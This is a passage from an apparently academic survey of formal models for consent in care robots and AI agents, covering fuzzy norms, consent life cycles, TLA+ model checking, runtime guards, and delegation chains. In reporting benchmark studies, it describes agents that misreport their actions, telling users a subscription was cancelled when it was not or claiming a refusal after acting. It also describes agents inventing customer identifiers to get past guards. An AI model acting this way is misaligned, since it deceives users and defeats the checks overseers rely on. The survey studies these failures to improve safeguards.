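All these tools need a true-or-false answer to questions like whether the resident is dressed or highly distressed. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) propose fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. They also replace "unless" with a chain of "if", "then" and "else", because they consider the earlier logical treatment of "unless" ambiguous. Rule 3 is evidence for this view, since a programmer who writes "else" has to decide what happens in each case.

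The robot determines whether someone is dressed by adding up scores for the types of clothing they are wearing and comparing the total with a threshold that the user chooses. In one example, a top scores 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5 and a dress 1, and the threshold is 0.8. Someone wearing a shirt and trousers scores 0.9 and counts as dressed, while someone wearing a sock and a hat scores 0.23 and does not.

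Distress is harder to measure. The robot takes the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature, and works out how well each fits labels such as "old" or "high". Rules then link combinations of labels to low, medium or high distress, which count as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Each rule's weight *w* is the degree to which its least satisfied condition holds, and the final score is the weighted average

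D = Σ*wᵢDᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*.

In the worked example, the distress score is 0.635, above the 0.6 threshold for high distress, so the robot opens the curtains although the user is undressed. Assadi and Inverardi do not show the arithmetic, but a weight of 0.55 for medium distress and 0.45 for high would produce exactly this score, which is slightly closer to medium than to high. With a threshold of 0.65, the curtains would stay closed.

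Assadi and Inverardi present this as a way to resolve the dilemma between the user's privacy and the user's wishes and health. The threshold determines what the robot will do, but somebody has to choose it, and a choice between 0.6 and 0.65 is hard to discuss with a resident. The method also works with the other tools unchanged. Once the robot has compared its scores with the thresholds, the rule receives only true or false, so a model checker can verify it as before. The proof would not cover whether a racing heart means distress, a fever or a recent climb up the stairs.

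## Formal models of consent and its withdrawal, 2024–2025

Care robots that follow SLEEC rules reduce the user's agreement to one true-or-false value. Suppose a user falls and answers "yes" when the robot offers to call for help. The value becomes true, but it does not record whether the user agreed to a call to the support service or to a daughter, whether the robot may send camera images, or whether the "yes" still applies at the next fall. To check any of this, an engineer needs a record of who consents, to which action, for what purpose, under what conditions and until when.

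Apeiron, Dell’Anna and colleagues (2025) propose such a record in *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*. They want a software agent to work out for itself whether it needs consent, whom to ask, and whether the consent it has still holds. They start from *sovereignty*, the legal or moral rights people have over their bodies, belongings and knowledge. Social norms forbid others to infringe these rights. Consent is an act that removes the consequences of breaking such a norm, for a stated purpose and on stated conditions.

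### Four requirements from philosophy

Apeiron and colleagues draw four requirements for their model from the philosophical literature, each with an example.

| Requirement | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural necessity and sufficiency | Consent takes an outward act, and the act is enough | The owner of a suitcase silently abandons it at an airport and a stranger takes it; the owner has not consented |
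| Uniqueness | Consent covers one agent, action, goal and set of norms; any change makes it a new consent | A shopping site infers that a customer is pregnant and recommends products for pregnancy before she has asked for any |
| Feasibility | The receiver must be able to do what the consent is for | An owner lets a friend ride a motorcycle that the owner knows is broken |
| Temporality | Consent does not fade with time; it takes an act to change or revoke it | A parent lets a child drive the car and then falls asleep; the permission still holds |

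Under the first requirement, Renzo's father does not consent by silently deciding to let his son take the money. An insincere "yes" does count as consent. Apeiron and colleagues say they follow a hybrid view, in which consent requires both a mental act and a behavioural one. But their model records only what the parties communicate, so in practice it is close to the communication view.

The fourth requirement suits the sleeping parent better than a patient. A patient who agrees to a week of injections and becomes confused on the third day has done nothing to end the consent, so it continues unless the parties agreed beforehand that confusion would end it.

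### What the record contains

The model calls each record a *consent instance*. It has five parts:

⟨giver, receiver, *N*, *g*, *t*⟩.

*N* is the set of norms that the two parties agree on, *g* is the goal that the receiver states, and *t* is the action that needs consent. An action is a pair ⟨*p*, *r*⟩, where *p* is its effect and *r* is the resource it uses. When the receiver has asked for consent, *N* contains at least one authorisation and one commitment:

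authorisation = ⟨giver, receiver, *c*, ⟨*p*, *r*⟩⟩

commitment = ⟨receiver, giver, *p*, *g*⟩.

The authorisation allows the receiver to perform the action while condition *c* holds. This condition has the form *c*₁ ∧ ¬*c*₂, where *c*₁ switches the permission on and *c*₂ ends it. The commitment obliges the receiver to achieve the stated goal once the action has had its effect. The parties can add further norms; for example, somebody who lends a car for a house move might forbid the borrower from parking it on a dangerous street.

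Requiring a commitment is unusual, because we normally think that a person who gets permission to do something may still decide not to finish it. Apeiron and colleagues include the commitment to make the receiver state a purpose, which a program can then check against the commitment. They drop it for unsolicited consent, where the giver offers permission without being asked.

### Seven states

| State | Meaning | Possible next states |
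|---|---|---|
| Negotiating | The parties have not yet settled the norms | Active, Deferred |
| Deferred | They could not agree | end |
| Active | The agreed norms are in force | Unrealised, Renegotiate, Honoured, Violated |
| Unrealised | The authorisation expired before the receiver used it | end |
| Renegotiate | One party has withdrawn | end |
| Honoured | The receiver has kept every norm and achieved the stated goal | end |
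| Violated | Somebody has broken at least one norm | end |

Unsolicited consent skips negotiation and begins in the Active state. Either party can withdraw. Renegotiate is an end state despite its name, so new terms require a new instance.

A flat refusal and a failure to agree on details both end in Deferred. The general prohibition then stays in force, so the receiver may not act. This satisfies the earlier requirement to respect a refusal. But the receiver can immediately open a new negotiation, and the model does not limit how often it asks.

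### Asking and monitoring

Apeiron and colleagues give four algorithms for using the record:

1. Find who has to consent. The agent looks up the owner of the resource. If the agent owns it, or the norms already contain an authorisation for this action, it needs no consent. Otherwise it must ask the owner.
2. Ask. The agent opens an instance with no norms, states its goal and negotiates. The instance becomes Active if the parties agree and Deferred if they do not.
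3. Combine the two. The agent runs the first algorithm and, if necessary, the second. If it gets consent, it adds the new norms to those already in force, so that its next check will find them.
4. Monitor each Active instance. The monitor applies four tests in order. If the authorisation has expired unused, the result is Unrealised. If any agreed norm is broken, it is Violated. If the receiver has fulfilled all of them, it is Honoured. If a party has withdrawn, it is Renegotiate.

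The first algorithm looks for one owner, because the model assumes each resource has only one. If Alice uploads a picture that also shows Bob, the picture is hers, so an agent that wants to use it asks only Alice. In *Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence*, Apeiron (2025) lists group photos, where each person may consent to something different, among the unsolved problems.

### Facebook's Tag Suggestions

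Apeiron and colleagues take their running example from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. In Case 122, Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature scanned users' photos and suggested who was in them. The first version allegedly stored facial biometric data without consent, which Illinois law forbids. The researchers ask how Facebook, or an agent acting for it, could have avoided this if it meant no harm.

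Their model begins with three standing prohibitions. Without the user's consent, Facebook may not scan the user's photo, store biometric data from it or delete the user's account. The user then agrees to the following:

authorisation = ⟨user, Facebook, uploaded ∧ ¬account_deleted, ⟨scanned, photo⟩⟩

commitment = ⟨Facebook, user, scanned, tag_suggested⟩.

Facebook may scan a photo from when the user uploads it until the user deletes the account, and must suggest a tag after scanning it. The authorisation lifts the prohibition on scanning, but storing biometric data is still a violation because no authorisation permits it.

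Comparing the agreed authorisation with the standing prohibitions reveals the violation, and an agent could do this in advance with the first algorithm. If it entered "store biometric data" as the action, the algorithm would find that the user owns the photo and has not authorised this use, and would return the user as the person to ask. This works only if the programmer has the agent treat storage as a separate action, because the agent would not run the check if storage were treated as part of scanning.

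The monitor, in contrast, would miss the violation because it tests only the norms inside the consent instance, which cover scanning and tagging. If Facebook scanned the photo, suggested a tag and also stored the biometric data, it would have complied with both agreed norms, and the monitor would class the consent as Honoured. The parties could prevent this by adding the prohibition on storage to the agreed norms, which the model allows. Making the monitor test the standing norms too would be more reliable.

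### Results that depend on when the monitor runs

The monitor has two more weaknesses, which appear when we apply its four tests to different sequences of events. In each row, the user has already agreed to the scan.

| What happens before the monitor runs | Sensible result | Monitor's result |
|---|---|---|
| The user deletes the account, and Facebook has not scanned the photo | Unrealised | Unrealised |
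| Facebook scans the photo and suggests a tag | Honoured | Honoured |
| Facebook scans the photo and is about to suggest a tag | Active | Violated |
| The user withdraws, then Facebook scans the photo and suggests a tag | Violated | Honoured |
| Facebook scans the photo, then withdraws without suggesting a tag | Violated | Violated |

The third row goes wrong because the commitment has no deadline. By the paper's definition, Facebook breaks it if the photo is scanned and no tag has appeared, which is briefly true in every well-behaved run. Violated is an end state, so the commitment stays violated even if a tag arrives a second later. A commitment to suggest a tag within, say, one minute would solve the problem.

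The fourth row matters more, because the monitor's result does not show the user's withdrawal. The monitor tests for fulfilled norms before it tests for withdrawal, and Facebook has fulfilled both norms. Facebook's own check beforehand would not have stopped the scan either, since the authorisation stays in force until the monitor removes it. The photo app that posted Bob's picture after he changed his mind had much the same fault.

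Moving the test for withdrawal to the top would be a poor fix. The fourth and fifth rows would both become Renegotiate, which still does not count as a violation, even though in the fifth Facebook takes what it wanted and does not keep its side of the bargain. The monitor needs the times of both the withdrawal and the scan, because it currently records that each has happened but not which came first.

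The printed model also contains two errors that would affect anyone programming it. In one use case, a user whose account has been hacked gives Facebook unsolicited permission to delete it. The condition that ends the permission is printed as "the account is not deleted", which is true from the start, so the monitor would class the permission as Unrealised before Facebook could use it. The definition of a consent instance also lists the giver before the receiver, but the algorithms reverse this order, so a program that mixed the two would record that Facebook had given consent to the user.

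### Consent that was never valid

The model treats the negotiation as a black box that returns either an agreement or a failure. If an employee agrees because the boss has threatened to fire anyone who refuses, the result is the same Active instance as if the employee had agreed freely. The same is true for a patient with severe dementia or a user who misunderstood the request. Of Singh's nine criteria for valid consent, the model captures visibility well and honesty in part, through the stated goal. It does not represent free will, capacity, attention or the power one party has over the other.

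The condition of the authorisation can be any logical formula, so a designer could add "not coerced" to it, but the program would usually have no way to check whether that was true.

The life cycle also has no state for consent that looked valid but was not. Suppose a hospital learns after an operation that relatives had threatened the patient into agreeing. The state Renegotiate would be wrong because it treats everything before the withdrawal as permitted, and Violated would be wrong because the surgeon kept to all the agreed norms. The hospital needs a way to record that the consent was never valid, although the surgeon had good reason to rely on it.

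Apeiron and colleagues write that their model makes it possible to identify insincere consent and deception and to determine who is culpable. The model allows for an agent whose stated goal differs from its real one, but the monitor compares conduct with the stated goal, so it can detect when an agent breaks a promise but not when it hides a motive. Their paper also lists the severity of violations and a system for determining culpability among the questions for future research.

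It also plans a user study to compare the model's results with people's intuitions about consent. A master's thesis from Utrecht, *Operationalizing Consent as an Abstraction for Responsible Autonomy in Sociotechnical Systems*, tests the model on simulated agents that have to share resources responsibly. The agents have one of three personas, and the thesis varies how sensitive they are to consent and examines the consequences for each persona and for the whole system. It also includes a feasibility test, from which it concludes that large language models can take in the consent model and reason about it. Simulations like these can show how a society of programs fares when its members follow the model, but the user study is still needed to find out whether people would agree that a given act had been consented to.

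### From a recorded choice to a cookie

In *Model-Checking the Implementation of Consent*, Pardo and Le Métayer (2024) assume that a person has already recorded a choice about personal data and ask whether the software that collects the data complies with it. Their standard is the GDPR, under which consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous".

They record choices in PILOT, a language for privacy policies. A PILOT policy names a type of data, who may collect it and on what condition, the purposes they may use it for, the date by which they must erase it, and any companies they may pass it to. Both sides have a policy. The person's policy sets limits, and the company's policy is a promise about what it will do. The company may receive the data only if

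*p*(company) ⊑ *p*(person),

which means that the company's policy is at least as restrictive. Each of its purposes must fall under a purpose that the person allows, it must not keep the data for longer, and each transfer it plans must fit one that the person has accepted.

In the main example, a flight search site offers four choices about cookies. Alice has set a policy in advance. She accepts cookies for special offers until 21 December 2024, but only over an encrypted connection, and she allows no transfers.

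| Choice | The flight site may | A partner hotel site may | Fits Alice's policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | use cookies only where necessary | do nothing | yes |
| 2 | also show special offers until 21 December | do nothing | yes, if the connection is encrypted |
| 3 | also show special offers until 21 December | show hotel adverts until 19 April | no |
| 4 | collect cookies to pass on | show hotel adverts until 19 April | no |

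Alice's browser could make this comparison for her, so she would not have to click through a banner on every site.

The fourth choice does not work as described. Its policy gives the flight site a retention time of 0 to show that the site may not use the cookies for anything extra. But by the paper's definitions, a company can collect data only before its retention time has passed, and no time comes before 0, so the site could never collect the cookies, let alone pass them on. The error makes the policy stricter on privacy than intended, but a user who picked this option would have agreed to an English description that does not match the formal policy.

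### Two requirements and two systems

Pardo and Le Métayer first describe an abstract system in which devices exchange policies and data through three events. A company can *request* data and attach its policy, a person's device can *send* the data, and a company can *transfer* data to another company. The description specifies when each event may happen but not which program checks the conditions.

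They then design two systems as state machines, which a programmer could turn into code. In the cookie system, the browser receives a request, compares the two policies and either sends the data or goes back to waiting. The other system is for shopping centres that track visitors by recording the Bluetooth addresses of their phones. A tracking sensor picks up an address as soon as a phone comes within range, so it cannot send a request first. Instead, companies upload their policies to a public repository. The phone downloads them and broadcasts its address together with a policy that its owner accepts. A sensor that receives a policy other than its company's must discard the address.

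Pardo and Le Métayer wrote all this in TLA+, a specification language with its own model checker that engineers at Amazon and Microsoft have used. They checked two requirements on the abstract system:

- If a company holds a person's data under policy *p*, then *p* ⊑ *p*(person).
- If a company has collected data from a person's device, that device has received a policy from the company covering this type of data.

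The formal version of the paper's first requirement is correct, but the verbal version reverses the comparison, which would require companies to be at least as permissive as the person.

Both requirements held for the abstract system. The checker also confirmed that each concrete system *refines* the abstract one, meaning that everything the concrete system can do corresponds to something the abstract system allows. The cookie and Bluetooth systems therefore meet both requirements too, along with any other requirement proved for every run of the abstract system.

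Refinement does not preserve requirements that something remain possible. A concrete system may do less than the abstract one allows, so it could leave out the runs in which Bob refuses and still uses the app. An engineer would have to check separately that each system includes those runs.

Each check took less than 10 seconds, but the model was very small, with one person, one item of data, two companies and three policies. It was the smallest model in which all three events could happen, and larger ones had too many states to search. Pardo and Le Métayer conjectured but had not yet proved that size makes no difference, because consent for one item does not affect consent for another and the small model already covers every kind of event. With only two companies, the model cannot represent data that passes through three companies.

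### What the cookie proof leaves out

The proof concerns who receives data and under which policy. The model has no event for using the data, so a flight site that accepted a policy limited to special offers and then used the cookie to set Alice's prices would violate neither requirement. The policies in the checked example are also always active, so the search never reaches a moment when a retention date has passed or a condition such as encryption fails, and it could not have revealed the problem with the fourth choice.

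The second requirement is a proxy for *informed* consent, but it is met once the policy reaches Alice's browser, whether or not she reads it. Pardo and Le Métayer therefore call it a necessary condition for informed consent. They do not try to verify that consent is freely given.

The two systems also differ in whom Alice has to trust. In the cookie system, her own browser withholds the data if the policies do not fit. In the shopping centre, her address reaches the sensor either way, and only the sensor's program can discard it. The proof covers only a sensor that runs this program, so a shopping centre that installed a different program could record everybody.

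### Joining the two

Apeiron and colleagues offer a representation that agents can reason with, but they prove nothing about a running system and list integrating the representation into a real system as a main limitation. Pardo and Le Métayer prove that two designs keep to recorded choices, but their programs only compare policies and cannot represent a broken promise or a withdrawal. The two records overlap enough that the approaches could plausibly be combined.

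| | Apeiron and colleagues | Pardo and Le Métayer |
|---|---|---|
| What needs consent | any action on somebody's resource | collecting or transferring data |
| Purpose | one stated goal | a set of allowed purposes |
| End of permission | any condition | an erasure date |
| Passing it on | needs its own consent | transfer rules in the policy |
| Duty to achieve the purpose | commitment | none |
| Withdrawal | ends the instance | no event for it |
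| Evidence | nine worked use cases | model checking of a small example |

To join them, an engineer would first write the seven-state life cycle in a language like TLA+. This can be done, since Kadaboina has model-checked a different seven-state life cycle in TLA+, for agents that accept other services' terms. A model checker could then test whether every Active consent can still become Honoured. That test would expose the broken motorcycle before the parties agreed on anything, whereas Apeiron and colleagues leave feasibility to the negotiation.

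The implementation would next need events for using data and for withdrawing consent. Pardo and Le Métayer published their TLA+ code as *Model-Checking the Implementation of Consent (Accompanying Artifact)* (2024), so others can extend it. Adding withdrawal would break their first requirement. Suppose the flight site requests Alice's cookie, her browser sends it, and she then replaces her policy with an empty one. The site now holds the cookie under a looser policy than her new one, and the checker would report a violation although the site has had no time to react.

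The requirement therefore has to concern what a company does after a withdrawal. With W for "unless", as before, the strict version for the hotel site is

□(withdraw ⇒ (¬use W consent)).

The hotel site cannot guarantee this, because it may use the cookie before it hears of the withdrawal. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same risk for software agents that hand work to one another, since one agent may go on acting after the user has revoked consent. A version that the site could satisfy has two parts:

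□(told ⇒ (¬use W consent))

□(withdraw ⇒ ◇≤*d* told).

The first part applies to the hotel site's program, which must stop once it receives the message. The second applies to the network and the flight site, which must deliver the message within time *d*. If the message can get lost, no proof about the hotel site's program can establish the second part.

One way to avoid this is to have the hotel site's permission expire every hour unless the site renews it with whichever server stores Alice's choice. If she withdraws, the renewal fails and use stops within the hour, even if nobody notifies the hotel site. The authorisation in Apeiron and colleagues' model can already express such an expiry. The drawback is that a broken connection also ends consent that nobody has withdrawn, which hardly matters for hotel adverts but could be dangerous for a device that sends a patient's heart readings to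 a doctor.

Finally, somebody would have to show that the code matches the verified design. *Context Specification Language for Formal Verification of Consent Properties* (2023) introduces CASTT, a tool engineers can use to verify consent properties first on a model of the system and later on its code.

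## Checking consent while agents run and delegate, 2026

An engineer can compare code with a verified design only if the agent's decisions are written in code. In many newer agents, a large language model, a neural network trained on text, makes the decisions instead. The surrounding software gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a calendar or an airline's booking system, and the model proposes which tool to use next.

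A language model has no symbolic beliefs and plans for a tool like AJPF to step through, and it can answer the same request differently each time. *Formal Raising* says current techniques cannot realistically verify the internals of arbitrary language models, and recommends specifying the parts around the network, such as tool calls and stored memory.

Proofs about these agents therefore mostly concern a guard between the model and its tools, or the plan that the model proposes. For a guard, an engineer can assume that the model may propose any action at any moment, much as verification with AJPF allowed for any sensor report. If the guard still allows only actions that have consent, the result holds for any model. The server that checked Bob's answer before publishing his picture was such a guard. But the proof does not cover actions that bypass the guard, and it does not show that the agent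 will ask Bob when it should.

A check on an agent's whole plan could find, for example, that step five needs consent that no earlier step obtains. In their survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) point out that such checks need a finite plan fixed in advance, while most deployed agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last.

### How often agents ask first

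The model still decides when to ask the user, and for now researchers can only measure how well it decides. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 16 kinds of irreversible request, such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. In some runs two reservations matched the name, so the agent should have asked which one the user meant. The team varied how much the search tool showed about the second reservation.

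| What the search returns | 36 earlier agents: runs in which they acted | Three newest models: runs in which they acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only match | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two matches, with no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The earlier agents often cancelled the reservation they could see, even though the search result showed that there were two. When the search result included this count, the newest Claude and GPT models as of October 2026 always opened the second record and then did not cancel. When the only warning was in the tool's description, which said that it returns just the first match, they cancelled in 38–81% of runs. With no sign of a second match, they cancelled almost every time. Zhao and colleagues prove that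 if everything an agent can read is the same whether one record matches or two, it will act before asking equally often in both cases. The tool therefore has to reveal the second Sophia Silva, who has not consented to a cancellation and may lose her flight.

In a simulated shop, the team added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the person making the request. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the lookup also checked the customer's street, task completion stayed close to its level without the second customer, provided the user knew the address and gave it truthfully.

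Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for observing what it does. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) had ten models judge proposed actions and then carry out the same tasks with tools. All ten chose to ask the user less often when acting than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgements and 4.2% of its tasks. The two settings differed in several ways, including whether the model saw a proposed action, so the cause is unclear. Pochampally also tested three models with a written rule that settled whether to ask, and they made the right decision at least 97% of the time. This is a good reason to write down rules about consent instead of leaving the decision to the model's judgement.

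Neither study measures what agents do after a refusal. Pochampally answered every question with a yes, and Zhao and colleagues' main tests consisted of a single request. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) comes closer. Its agents try to cancel a subscription while the company offers a discount or a pause. The models treated an instruction to cancel as a refusal of these offers only if the user had ruled them out beforehand. In 184 of the 440 obstructed attempts that ended without a cancellation, the agent told the user that the subscription was cancelled. One very small model accounted for 108 of the 184. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which agents take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. To find out whether an agent respected a refusal, an auditor should therefore check the tool's log rather than the agent's report.

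### An enforcer for a care robot

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, from April 2026, presents a working guard for SLEEC rules, the "when … then … unless" rules of the care-robot studies. The guard runs beside the robot's ordinary control software and has three parts:

1. The monitor turns sensor data into the conditions that the rules mention, such as "the room is too warm".
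2. When a condition changes, the enforcer runs an executable version of the rules to find out what the robot must now do.
3. The executor translates each duty into tasks, which the robot's own software carries out ahead of anything it had planned.

The test case is a humanoid robot that helps diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. It has nine rules, one of which concerns consent to share data. If somebody asks for a patient's medical data, the robot must share them unless the patient has not consented or the person asking is not authorised. In either of those cases, it must refuse and explain why.

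The enforcer intervenes when a rule's conditions become true, rather than checking every action. If the robot's planner uploaded the data without anyone asking for them, the rule would not apply and the enforcer would do nothing. A guard on the tool that sends data would catch the upload.

The team ran 750 tests with randomly chosen conditions, and in each one the enforcer produced the duties that the rules require. It added 76 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. The time to evaluate the rules grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but a rule set the size of the largest published example the team found took about 15 milliseconds. These tests used simulated sensor readings. The team demonstrated only one rule, about exercise, on a real humanoid robot, where time limits such as "after one minute" did not yet work.

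The tests compare the enforcer with the rules, so they can't reveal a mistake in the rules themselves. The rule about asking permission contains one, at least as printed. If a patient wants privacy but the room is too warm, the robot should ask for permission to keep the door open. A last exception requires it to do nothing if "permission was not asked". At the start of a session nobody has asked, so the robot never asks and the session never begins. The team presumably meant that the robot should wait if it has already asked, since two companion rules deal with the patient's answer.

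Four experts had reviewed the rules. The random tests could not have exposed the fault either, because they could set "permission asked" to true without the robot ever having asked. A liveness requirement would have found it:

□(ready ∧ private ∧ too_warm ⇒ ◇ask).

### Guards around language models

A guard for a language-model agent may also have to interpret a conversation. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tests JevAct, a guard that intercepts selected actions before they run. JevAct uses ordinary code to check facts in the tools' records and a separate model to estimate the answers to questions about the conversation. Across eleven agents, it consistently improved results on telecom tasks but had mixed results on airline tasks. If the policy required a customer's consent and the customer gave it in the conversation, JevAct would have only an estimated probability that the customer had agreed.

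Blocking an action may also lead the agent to try to bypass the block. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a guard stopped up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules. Yet in most settings, fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly, partly because the agents invented customer identifiers to get past the checks. The study used two fairly small open models, so stronger ones may do better. But an agent that needs a user's consent to finish its task could invent that too. The guard should therefore accept consent only from a source the agent cannot write to, such as a button on the user's phone.

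Another system in the survey, Agent-C, replaces a forbidden tool call with a permitted one instead of only blocking it. This raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its rate of useful task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. If a call is forbidden because consent is missing, the obvious replacement is a request for consent.

Someone also has to write the rule that the guard enforces, and language models can make mistakes in it that are hard to notice. In one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Of its translations, 96.1% were well formed but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to current models. However often such errors occur, a model checker will accept a well-formed rule with the wrong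 meaning and may report that the agent complies with it.

The survey covers 38 studies and rates nine of the field's main claims on GRADE, a medical scale for strength of evidence. It gives seven claims the lowest rating, Very Low, which means that more and larger studies would probably produce substantially different figures. These seven include the claims about blocked agents, meaning lost in translation and perfect compliance in closed domains. It rates the other two Moderate, but neither is evidence that a guard works. One is that no agent in a large 2024 benchmark scored above 60% for safety, and the other is that language models usually produce well-formed temporal logic.

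The ratings may even be too high. Dantas and colleagues started each claim at High and marked it down, whereas GRADE normally starts observational studies at Low. When they repeated their search in September 2026, they also found ten eligible studies that they had missed in their original search in May.

Users also need a way to take a permission back. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of research systems and commercial products, found that most commercial agents let users change permissions they have given, but few research systems do. But commercial agents tend either to ask for permission constantly or to leave enforcement to another AI model, which the user cannot always control.

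### A permission that widens over two handovers

So far one agent has received the consent and acted on it. Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, asks what happens when robots pass tasks to each other. The proposed answer, CoRVE, starts from a record with six parts:

⟨*H*, *A*, *S*, *T*, *E*, *P*⟩.

*H* is the person who consents, *A* the permitted actions, *S* the places, *T* the time window and *E* the excluded actions. *P* is whether the robot may pass the permission on, which is "no" unless the person says otherwise. CoRVE is a design that nobody has built.

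At each handover, a tracker would compare the new instruction with the original consent. If *S*₀ is the set of combinations of action, place and time that the person allowed, and *C*ₙ the set after *n* handovers, then

creep = 1 − |*C*ₙ ∩ *S*₀| / |*C*ₙ|.

This is the share of the new instruction that falls outside the original permission.

In one of Haklidir's scenarios, a resident tells a household hub to "keep the house tidy". Suppose, for illustration, that the hub reads this as permission to sweep, wipe and put things away in the kitchen and living room today.

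| Handover | Instruction | Outside the original permission | Outside the previous instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub to kitchen robot | sweep, wipe, put things away, take expired food out of the fridge | 1 of 4 (creep 0.25) | 1 of 4 |
| Kitchen robot to delivery robot | take expired food out of the fridge, throw it away | 2 of 2 (creep 1) | 1 of 2 |

Each step looks like a small extension of the one before, yet the resident allowed none of what the delivery robot ends up doing. CoRVE requires fresh consent from the person for any action that cannot be undone, so it would stop the robot from throwing the food away and would show the resident a list of the items. But the hub should have stopped earlier. The resident never said that the hub could pass the permission on, so under CoRVE's default *P* is "no" and even the first handover is forbidden. Haklidir's account of the scenario does not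 apply this default.

For actions that can be partly undone, CoRVE relies on a risk score, a weighted sum of how irreversible the action is, how long ago the person consented, how many handovers there have been and how vague the permission was. Haklidir works through the case of a patient who agreed to "daily care" from a robot nurse. Three hours and several robots later, a bedside robot is about to give the patient medicine by mouth:

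| Factor | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Time since consent (3 of at most 8 hours) | 0.375 | 0.2 | 0.075 |
| Depth of delegation (3 of at most 5) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Vagueness of the permission | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

The total of 0.495 is above the chosen threshold of 0.45, so the robot must ask again. But the score has no term for whether the patient permitted the action. If the robot gave the medicine straight away, time would contribute nothing and the total would be 0.42, below the threshold. CoRVE's first layer would detect that medicine is not among the permitted actions, but Haklidir does not make that finding sufficient to stop the robot. It should be sufficient, because otherwise a robot could act without permission as long as it acted quickly.

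A stricter and simpler rule would let each robot pass on only what it has itself received:

*C*₁ ⊆ *S*₀, *C*₂ ⊆ *C*₁, and so on.

Therefore, *C*ₙ ⊆ *S*₀ holds after any number of handovers, and each robot needs to check only one handover. The hub's instruction about the fridge would fail this check immediately. Haklidir uses *C*₁ ⊆ *S*₀ to describe what happens to consent, not as a check. If the relation always held, creep after the first handover would always be zero.

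Even this rule depends on how the hub interpreted the resident's words. If a language model took "tidy" to include throwing out old food, every handover would pass. Haklidir's evaluation consists of three such scenarios, with weights and a threshold chosen for illustration. CoRVE also cannot yet send a withdrawal of consent down the chain.

### What an agent accepted, clause by clause

Agents also hand work to services that other organisations run, and these have terms of their own. Kadaboina's Anumati, from April 2026, has gone further than CoRVE. It has published code, a model-checked design and a small demonstration. Kadaboina had earlier built a system that recorded which version of a company's terms each user had accepted. Half the users spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. The records proved that people had clicked, but not that they had understood or complied. Software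 can at least be made to process every clause, and Anumati requires it to leave three kinds of record:

- The service publishes its policy as a list of claims. Each is a permission, a prohibition or an obligation with a fixed identifier.
- The calling agent files a consent record with an entry for every claim, stating whether it understood the claim and whether it disputes it. Each record points to the one before. The service must block any tool that a disputed claim governs.
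- Before each use of a tool, the agent files an adherence event. This cites the relevant claim, gives the decision (permit, deny or escalate) and explains it in words.

In the demonstration, a marketing agent calls a data-analysis service. The service's policy limits how long callers may keep session data and forbids using the data for behavioural profiling or sharing it with third parties. The agent accepts the policy and then makes two calls. It denies the first, whose stated purpose is profiling, before the tool runs. The second, for statistical analysis, goes through. The calling agent supplies the stated purpose itself, so a dishonest agent could profile customers under the label "statistical analysis".

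Kadaboina calls the result "proof of adherence", but an adherence event records what the agent decided before it acted, so it cannot show that the agent deleted the data on time a month later. The service also cannot verify that the agent understood a claim, because the agent fills in that entry itself.

Kadaboina used a model checker to test nine properties of the protocol, and all nine held with at most three policy versions, two changes to the agent and four adherence events per consent. The central property is that an agent uses a tool only if at least one record in the chain accepts the terms, in whole or in part. Records are never deleted, so an agent that accepted version 1 and rejected version 2 could keep using the tool without violating this property. The other eight properties, as stated, don't rule this out either. The protocol itself may prevent it, but the property should require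 that the *latest* record accepts the terms. The rule that consent must merely come before any use of data had the same gap when Bob changed his mind.

### Is an agent's acceptance its user's consent?

An agent's acceptance may legally bind its user. Kadaboina cites section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a US model law, under which software can form a contract that binds a person who is unaware of it. This rule determines who must honour the terms, but not whether the person consented. Someone who has never seen the terms has no beliefs about them, so fails at least two of Singh's criteria, truth and cognition.

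The user may still have consented to something more general. Suppose Alice tells her agent that it may accept any terms that cost less than £20 and keep her pictures private. When it accepts such terms, it uses a permission she knowingly gave. If it accepts terms that let the service sell her pictures, she has not consented, even if a court would hold her to the contract.

Anumati's consent record names the user but documents the agent's reading of the terms. To establish consent, an engineer would also need a record of the user's limits and a check that the terms fall within them. CoRVE's six-part record could hold many of these limits, and Pardo and Le Métayer's comparison of cookie policies shows how the check could work.

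Anumati does address one problem that human consent does not have. The agent that accepted the terms may later run on a different language model, which might interpret "aggregate" differently. Each record therefore contains a fingerprint of the agent's model, tools and instructions, and if any of these change, the agent must evaluate every claim again. Alice might also want a say, since she gave permission to the agent as it was before the change.

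The session data in the demonstration also describe the behaviour of customers, who are not party to the agreement. Profiling them would put their privacy at risk. Both agents could keep perfect records of their terms without anyone having asked the customers for their consent.

### Using formal rules during training

None of these guards and records change the language model itself. *Formal Raising*, from October 2026, proposes using formal properties during training. A checker would compare possible actions in a situation, and developers would turn its verdicts into training examples, feedback or harder exercises. The checker would also screen the finished system's actions.

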